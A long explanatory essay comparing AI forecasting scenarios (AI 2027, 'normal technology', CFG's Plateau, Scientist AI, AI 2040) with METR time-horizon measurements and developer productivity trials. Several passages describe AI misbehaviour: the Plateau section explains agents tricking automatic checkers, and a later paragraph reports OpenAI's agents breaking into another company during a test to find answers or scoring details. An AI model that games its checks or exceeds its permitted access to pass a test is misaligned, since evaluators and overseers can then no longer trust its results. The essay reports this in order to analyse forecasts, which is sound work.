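In this future, agents do more and more of the work while people specify what they want and supervise the results. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is close to Gwern's economic argument. They would rather restrict what each agent can reach, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs, and have simpler and more trusted AIs check it.

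Gwern's objection still applies to this lighter supervision, because a company could save money by dropping it too. They reply that a badly controlled agent makes too many costly mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can add to the cost. This is convincing when the company deploying the agent soon pays for its errors, but less so when the harm falls on somebody else or when agents become reliable enough that checking them seems like a waste of time.

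They also doubt that greater intelligence would give an AI much power over events. Some outcomes, such as elections, depend on so many unpredictable things that the best human forecasters may already predict them almost as well as anyone could. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are among the few claims in the essay that a single well-designed study could contradict.

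Most of the others are harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a sudden advance in capability shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. They say the world in 2027 will be much like it was in 2025. Evidence against their view would have to come from deployment. They would be wrong if, within a few years, companies in fields such as medicine and finance handed important decisions to unsupervised agents and benefited from doing so.

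*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts do not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Effects can be gradual at first and still become unlike anything that electricity caused. The objection is strong because AI 2027 also begins with agents that few people use regularly. Slow adoption in 2025 or 2026 therefore fits both that scenario and the view that AI is like earlier technologies.

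Second Thoughts summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no quick route to an AI so general and capable that it behaves unlike past technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI even when it is tempting to stop. If companies stopped, they would be going against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, but the pair's forecast that market forces would keep people in control would also have failed.

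### The 2026 restatement

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) restated the position and announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They chart views of AI on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. People who take only the technology seriously expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing professions and rules. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both seriously, and think too few people try.

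Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Unlike most defenders of the status quo, they also ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by accepting some tests on computer models. Their forecast of slow change is less firm than it sounds, because they are also trying to speed up parts of that change.

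The new statement keeps the main claim, that human and organisational change will set the pace, and calls AI transformative more plainly. It gives much more attention to AI that automates AI research, which the 2025 essay hardly discussed. Measuring progress towards such automation is now the first item on the group's research agenda. The group expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, but sees a "growing chasm" between tasks that a program can check and open-ended ones. In its first tests, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

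That gives critics something more specific to dispute. If reviewers began to accept such papers regularly, that would undermine one reason for thinking that institutions will have decades to adapt, though it would not prove that institutions change any faster.

### Plateau: agents that satisfy the checker

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios without choosing among them. They vary according to whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each has two endings. The scenarios are not wholly independent of AI 2027, because CFG got informal feedback from that project and other scenario projects.

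In "Plateau", companies run short of good training data and turn to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, such as one that marks calculus or a script that confirms whether an agent placed the right shopping order. The method works very well on narrow tasks. But each new field needs its own checker, and agents often learn to trick the checker without learning the job. Companies then have coding agents write the checkers, but those are even easier to trick.

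For example, suppose the script that grades a shopping agent looks only for a page containing the words "order confirmed". Reinforcement learning would then reward the agent for buying the right item, buying the wrong item, or finding a way to display the words without buying anything. If cheating is easier than buying the right item, more training makes the agent better at cheating while its recorded success rate goes up.

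Specialised agents still become useful in this scenario. Accountants use them every day by late 2025, and coding agents are routine by mid-2026, but general agents keep losing track of long tasks. Progress levels off in late 2026 and investors lose interest, until the leading company gambles on a training run five times larger than any other.

In one ending the run brings only modest gains, and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary product. In the other it succeeds, and agents suddenly become reliable over long periods. A rival then publishes a comparable model for anyone to download but withholds the scaffold that makes it a dependable agent. Enthusiasts soon write their own scaffolds. By December 2027 others have removed the model's protections against misuse, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. The hacking does great harm, although the agents have no aims of their own.

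"Plateau" depends on progress stalling and money running out, and neither had happened by late 2026. Models kept improving, and by the middle of the year investment had passed even Aschenbrenner's projections. The idea of agents that try to satisfy the checker at the expense of the task has held up better, though evidently even very capable agents can do this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company during a test, apparently looking for the answers or for details of how the test was scored.

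In CFG's "Big AI" scenario, agents carry out long jobs in programming, finance and drug discovery but aren't quite reliable enough to work without people. The biggest change is that a few companies come to control the agents everyone depends on. In the darker ending, even governments can't challenge these companies. The scenario would look less likely if many suppliers offered comparable agents, or if agents no longer needed human partners.

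### The British government's five futures for 2030

Governments have also written scenarios, mainly to test policies. The UK Government Office for Science published five for 2030 in *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), well before AI 2027. Agents are central to "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which freely available systems in the late 2020s can divide a goal into smaller ones and learn to use whatever software they need. They cause serious accidents because they pursue the goal with little regard for side effects. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company releases a system it calls AGI, the evidence seems to support the description, and people worry about whether anyone can control it.

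Agents play a smaller part in the other three scenarios. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", fairly narrow systems automate enough jobs to provoke a public backlash. In "AI Wild West", many moderately capable systems are in circulation, and criminals use them heavily. In "AI Disappoints", companies slowly introduce narrow tools, while technical problems and disappointed investors hold back anything more ambitious.

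The office attached no probabilities to the five scenarios, so a single event can't show the set to be wrong. The set would fail at its purpose if the world of 2030 resembled none of them, which is unlikely because they cover such a wide range. "AI Disappoints" already looks doubtful for programming, where general agents were in regular use by 2026, several years before the scenario's date.

### Scientist AI: a system that explains and predicts

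All these scenarios assume that companies will build general agents if they can. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, thinks they should first build a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. He and his co-authors set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), and he later founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

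A Scientist AI would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how likely each theory is. The other uses those theories to answer questions. It would treat a sentence on the internet as evidence that somebody wrote the sentence, which might have many explanations, and not as something to believe or imitate. To answer a question, it would average over the theories:

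P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The averaging matters most when the system is judging danger. Suppose a proposed experiment might cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 90% chance of being right, the risk is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 10% chance of being right, the risk is 30%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 0.1%, but the weighted average is about 3.1%. If the people in charge had set a limit of 1%, the experiment would not go ahead.

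Bengio and his co-authors want training to reward only accurate probabilities, not the effect an answer has on the world. This is meant to prevent the problem in Yudkowsky's story of the dying patient, in which a forecast came true because the patient read it. For any question and body of data there is one correct set of probabilities, so a system that gave them would in principle have no room for hidden aims. A real system could only approximate them, because nobody can list every possible theory, and it is uncertain whether an approximation would be equally free of aims.

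One objection is that a company using agents will finish work sooner than a competitor whose staff have to read a Scientist AI's answers. A more serious objection is that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answer. The design makes this no harder than adding a scaffold to a language model.

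Bengio and his co-authors reply partly that the system could be used alongside agents. It could estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high, so a company could keep its agents and add the safeguard. A Scientist AI could also speed up research, including research into whether safe agents are possible. However, the safeguard takes time and computing power, and a company in a hurry could switch it off, so the proposal still needs regulation or agreements between competitors. It would fail technically if accurate prediction at this level required an AI that chooses its own experiments, as Gwern suggests in his second argument, or if the trained system developed aims anyway.

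### Aguirre's case for keeping AI a tool

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, puts more weight on law. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines the AGI he wants to prevent as a system with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, because he sees the danger in combining all three. A system with only one or two of these can still count as a tool. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot is general but waits for instructions. Some agents are tools by this definition, so Aguirre draws the line in a different place than Karnofsky did.

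He would enforce the line mainly by limiting computing power. He proposes a cap of about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, and developers would account for the chips they use. Companies that combine the three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Makers of narrow or passive systems would face lighter rules. He also sees liability as a way to counter commercial pressure, because it makes the most dangerous products expensive to sell.

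Countries are harder to restrain, since one that stops may fear that a rival won't. Aguirre answers that if nobody can control AGI, the country that builds it first loses control first, so each government has a selfish reason to hold back and to make sure that others do too. Very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, which should make cheating easier to detect. The appeal to self-interest works only on governments that share his view of the danger, because a government that expects to control its AGI still has a strong reason to race.

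Fixed limits also become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then after three years a training run at Aguirre's limit would achieve what had once required 27 times as much computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also have started late in CFG's "Plateau", a scenario in which AI progress levels off, because the largest models pass 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. The proposal would fail if developers could build autonomous, general and highly intelligent systems using too little computing power for anyone to notice.

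### AI 2040: agents everywhere, held at one level

In July 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, while Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list.

Plan A lets agents become general and autonomous but controls how fast they improve. The agreement bans the kind of runaway AI research that OpenBrain carries out in 2027, and progress continues at roughly its earlier pace. In the mid-2030s, when AIs can do anything the best human experts can, the governments pause further improvement. The number of AIs keeps rising, and countries use tradable limits on computing power to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. The change is still fast by ordinary standards,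 with only 8% of Americans in paid jobs by 2036 or 2037.

The pause is meant to give people time to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims match what its developers intend. Expert-level AIs would do much of the research, and independently trained AIs would monitor them. If the problem remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

Either country could gain a lot by secretly breaking the agreement. Plan A therefore requires companies to publish their AI research and open their research data centres to verification, though customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. The forecasters estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, which would leave little for a hidden project.

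A long pause also creates a danger, because chips accumulate while it lasts. If computing power doubled every year, 32 times as much would be available for a new race after five years. If the agreement collapsed, the plan would therefore let each side destroy the data centres built since it began. Some of these would be in third countries, where a rival could disable them without starting a war.

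A reader of the announcement objected that the plan assumes political leaders will soon think about AI as safety researchers do, and that an American government that thought this way might take over the companies. The forecasters give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan is carried out. Governments could ignore the plan without showing that it was a bad one, but evidence that a covert project could keep up with the public ones would be a much stronger reason to doubt it.

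### Where the scenarios make different predictions

The proposals from Bengio, Aguirre and the AI Futures Project describe what people ought to do, so their success depends on decisions that nobody has yet made. AI 2027, "AI as Normal Technology" and "Plateau" describe what will or could happen without such decisions, and here the disagreements are easier to observe:

| What to look for | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology | Plateau |
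|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' results on open-ended work | Improve quickly in 2027, as models learn to judge such work | Improve through use in real workplaces | Stay poor, because each field needs its own checker |
| The pace of AI research | Algorithms improve 50 times faster by September 2027 | Outside limits prevent a runaway | Levels off in late 2026 |
| Supervision of important work | Fades first inside AI companies | Becomes a larger part of people's jobs | Continues, because agents are unreliable |
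| Money for larger training runs | Keeps growing | No specific forecast | Dries up |
| Ordinary work in late 2027 | AIs do a quarter of the remote jobs of 2024 | Much as in 2025 | Cheaper and more specialised tools |
| Forecasting world events | AI surpasses everyone by the end of 2027 | AI gains no meaningful lead over trained teams | No specific forecast |

Ordinary work is a poor test before the second half of 2027, because in AI 2027 the public cannot use the most capable agents until July of that year. Open-ended research is a better early test, because AI 2027 depends on agents becoming good at it by about the middle of 2027, and Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat their tests regularly with improved models.

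## 2025–2026: measuring the length of task an AI can finish

Open-ended work is hard to score, so researchers have mostly tracked agents on tasks that a program can check. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. AI Futures Project extended the trend in this measure to estimate when the superhuman coder in AI 2027 would arrive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a paper by two Berkeley statisticians, calls METR's work a key source of guidance for readers undecided between AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology".

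### How METR calculates a time horizon

In early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit a solution, and a program that checks whether the solution succeeds. A task might be to write a function or train a classifier. The longest tasks take a person about 30 hours.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task usually gets about four attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. For 29% of the tasks, METR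 could not get usable timings and used an expert's estimate.

The AI then gets the same instructions, inside a scaffold that supplies its tools. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent makes six attempts at each task, within limits on tokens and time. Staff look for attempts that scored well by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, and correct those scores.

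The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, METR's original method assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and the log odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is given by log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is given by log₂ t = (α − 1.39)/β.

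METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of forum posts, gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve, with α about 4.01 and β about 0.565. For an eight-hour task, log₂ 480 is 8.91, so the log odds are 4.01 − 0.565 × 8.91 ≈ −1.02 and the chance of success is about 26%. The curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about 29 seconds or less. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

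The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR also requires a task to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

An AI with a 50% success rate tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. Because GPT-5 consistently failed on about a third of the tasks, extra attempts could not raise the share it completed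 at least once much above two thirds. Across 26 AIs, Nguyen and Fithian also found that an AI's attempts at a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a shorter account with the same title, METR (2025) wrote that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step, which fits the arithmetic of accumulating errors. METR added that agents still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant.

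By the end of 2025 the best models could complete most of the tasks, and METR needed harder ones. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat. This raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* shows how the new suite changed the estimates for models it had already tested:

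| Model | 50% horizon, original suite (minutes) | 50% horizon, enlarged suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All of these new estimates except GPT-4's were within the old margins of error, which were wide. Even on the enlarged suite, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve.

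The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models moved down and those for newer models moved up. Since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. The choice of starting year mattered more than the choice of suite. Over the whole period since 2019 the doubling time was still about 196 days, which is growth of about 3.6 times a year. Counting only from 2023 gives about 7 times a year, and counting from 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, or about 17 times a year. Extending these three rates a few years into the future produces very different forecasts.

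Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest measured horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

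The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly every task in the suite. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and METR had few tasks long enough for Opus 4.6 to fail that often. The estimate therefore depended on a handful of results on those long tasks, most of which nobody had timed. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

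METR published its next version of the chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one. Citing an account in *The Information*, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

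The two figures are consistent. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, and METR published those results 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been about six hours by November 2026.

### Two tests of judgment

METR's November update also included some tasks that require judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. METR's staff are good judges of this because they design evaluations professionally. But the result doesn't show how close the designs came to being useful. A design that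 needs an hour's correction and one that misunderstands the problem would both count as failures, although the first would save a researcher a lot of work.

In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is relevant to AI 2027, in which OpenBrain's training method depends on models judging open-ended work well by early 2027. Philosophy is a hard test, though, because human experts also disagree about it. Models might become good enough at judging machine learning experiments, which eventually produce results, and still judge philosophy poorly.

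Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and told *MIT Technology Review* that the results didn't surprise him. They match his group's finding that expert reviewers rejected papers by AI agents. All these tests are small and recent, whereas the time-horizon measurements cover seven years of models. The tests show that agents were weak at judgment in late 2026, but there is no trend yet from which to estimate when that might change.

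### What happens to the trend under other assumptions

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂ t with a flexible curve fitted to the results of all 26 AIs at once. The curve was close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that took a person 25 minutes were therefore about as hard for the AIs as tasks that took 3 minutes.

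Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave almost the same success curves. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well their two versions predicted results they had left out of the fitting. Both did better than the baseline on all twelve measures, though for most individual AIs the difference was too small to be sure of.

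They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their method also gives each AI a general ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The chart therefore seems to track real improvement at software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

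Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the November result. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond about 30 hours of human time. If it levels off again for a while, horizons could go from days to weeks with little improvement in the AI. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall even as the AI keeps getting better.

METR's analysis treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from two or three people or from an estimate. Another check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum member ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for this uncertainty widened the horizons' margins of error by 14%. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task. But a person who fails after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the quick successes suggest, and taking account of such failures raised the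 horizons by 28–47%.

A systematic error in the human times would have a larger effect. If it were as large as the typical difference between people, it could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor moves the line on the chart up or down without changing its slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress.

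ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which would change the slope. For example, METR may give its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster than an ordinary professional would. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

The choice of tasks can also favour particular models. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42, pointed out that the original results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included only six samples between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests, without making it better at other long tasks. The enlarged suite made this harder, but it still has only 31 long tasks.

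### Tidy tasks and untidy jobs

A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR itself rejects that reading, saying its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work because each comes with complete instructions and a program that can score the result.

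METR's contractors also start without knowing the project, as a new employee would. An agent with a two-hour horizon can therefore do roughly the work a newcomer does in two hours, which an employee who knows the code might finish much sooner.

Agents do worse when METR's tasks are messier. Their results are also substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Code can pass every test and still be so badly organised that a company won't use it.

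None of the tasks requires interacting with another person. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says a three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. The task suite can't distinguish the two. AI 2027 depends on this difference because its companies go from managing agents closely to hardly managing them.

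Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in tests where the agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, but they were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

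For some work, the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of its difficulty for an AI. METR found that this time had little to do with whether a model could answer questions about a video. Nguyen and Fithian cite a later study that found it to be a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of labour-market tasks. In such cases, "a one-hour task" doesn't describe a level of difficulty, and a longer horizon would be little evidence of which jobs an AI could do.

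### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

The day after METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam published the strongest argument against extrapolating the chart, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs on their own employees' work. OpenAI's figures came from a post about research acceleration, and Google's came from the model card (a technical description) for Gemini 4 Argon.

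Naam estimated that on METR's scale, the best AI available on 1 September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared each company's figure with an estimate for the same model, the ratios were 33 and 41. He also found that AI 2027's original forecast was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

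The internal figures can't be on the same scale as METR's. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's tasks in August 2025, so 12 minutes on the same scale would mean that OpenAI's staff were working with worse agents more than a year later.

One problem with Naam's comparison is that it uses estimates of METR's horizons instead of METR's own measurements. The estimates are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index has no unit of human time, so the conversion assumes that the past relationship between index scores and METR's horizons still holds. For the best models, the estimates also go well past 16 hours, the point beyond which METR had stopped trusting its own measurements.

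The ratios of 133 and 177 also compare one company's agents with the best from any company. Matching the models makes the ratios about four times smaller. METR's November result gives a rough check on these smaller ratios. If Astra's working week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. That is roughly 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's 33. So the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's work is probably real and large, but closer to a factor of 35 than 130.

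Part of the remaining gap may come from whose time is counted. METR uses the time that people new to a project would need. If a company instead uses the time its own staff would need, and they work three times as fast as newcomers, the same agent's horizon on the same tasks would be a third as long.

Another part may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam responds to in an addendum. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks, but real requests can depend on missing data or a mistaken idea. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent would have to succeed on about 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under five minutes. The drop is so large because the impossible requests use up most of the failures that an 80% horizon allows.

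Together, these two invented but plausible numbers would make the horizon about 16 times shorter. The remaining factor of about two could come from the untidiness that METR already acknowledges. Nobody has shown that this breakdown is right, and some of the causes would limit agents' usefulness however one counted them, since a manager has to deal with vague requests as well as clear ones. The companies' figures are therefore a better guide than METR's for deciding how long to leave an agent alone with ordinary work.

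OpenAI and Google may also not represent the whole industry. Naam considers whether Anthropic is far ahead, but Anthropic has published less about its internal work. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The most important question for the forecasts is whether the gap is growing. If horizons on real work were 33 times shorter but doubled just as fast, they would be about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the November rate. AI 2027's milestones would arrive late but in much the same order. If horizons on real work grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every month, and the chart is a poor basis for predicting when anything outside METR's suite will happen.

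Naam argues that they do grow more slowly. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% rose far less than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. Under METR's trend, horizons slightly more than double in four months. OpenAI's smaller rise is the most important evidence in his essay, but it covers only four months at one company. Employees may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hold down the success rate at any given length. OpenAI could separate these explanations by running each new model on the same set of its employees' real tasks.

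## 2025–2026: agents in use compared with the forecasts

In AI 2027, the personal assistants of mid-2025 bungle errands and have few regular users, while coding agents already save some programmers hours or days. The agents that companies sold in 2025 showed much the same difference between personal assistants and coding agents.

### What the agents of 2025 could do alone

OpenAI's Operator used ordinary websites by looking at screenshots of a browser and clicking, scrolling and typing. *Introducing Operator* (2025) gives filling in forms and ordering groceries as typical tasks. OpenAI described Operator as a change from "a passive tool to an active participant", but trained it to hand the browser back to the user for logins and payment details, and to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. It declined banking transactions and had trouble with slideshows and calendars. Axios'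 *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) observed that all the demonstrations involved things people could already do easily without an agent.

Deep research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, needed less supervision because it only read and wrote. A user gave it a question, and it searched the web and wrote a report from hundreds of sources. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported that it did in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. *New OpenAI 'Deep Research' Agent Turns ChatGPT into a Research Analyst* (Waters, 2025) gave the range as 5 to 30 minutes. So when AI 2027 described research agents that spend half an hour on a question, people could already buy such a product. Deep research is also close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, because although it chooses its own searches, it returns a report and leaves the user to act on it.

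In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator and deep research in ChatGPT agent, which could also run commands and edit spreadsheets. It could plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, though it still asked before paying. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) mentions that many of the requests people gave Operator were better suited to deep research, which suggests that they often wanted information more than they wanted a task carried out. Most paying users got 40 messages a month. On a test of editing real spreadsheets, the agent scored 45.5%, compared with 71.3% for people.

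Coding agents such as Claude Code gained regular users much faster. By September 2025 Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to a statement quoted in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). This fits Gwern's economic argument, because mistakes in code are easier to find and undo than mistaken purchases.

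The AI Futures Project judged its description of mid-2025 broadly accurate. As it had forecast, assistants struggled to attract users, and programmers gave agents more independence. Coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it expected, and fewer people than expected gave them instructions through Slack or Teams.

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Sales show that programmers wanted these products, but don't show whether the products helped them work faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI sped up programmers' work in a randomised trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers listed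 246 real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.

A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each job. If so, the developer could use any AI product or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The jobs took two hours on average. METR measured the effect as

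S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each job to be. A negative S means that AI saved time.

Developers in the trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

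Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. The confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%. They warned that the result provided little evidence about other programmers or later models.

The slowdown is less surprising given the length of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. A task that takes two hours for someone with five years' experience of the code would take a newcomer longer, so the developers were often using AI on tasks it would probably have failed to complete alone.

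The developers misjudged their own speed by about 39 percentage points, even though they had done the work themselves. This error matters more for later evidence, because surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them could be wrong by as much.

### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time returning developers took by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

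METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

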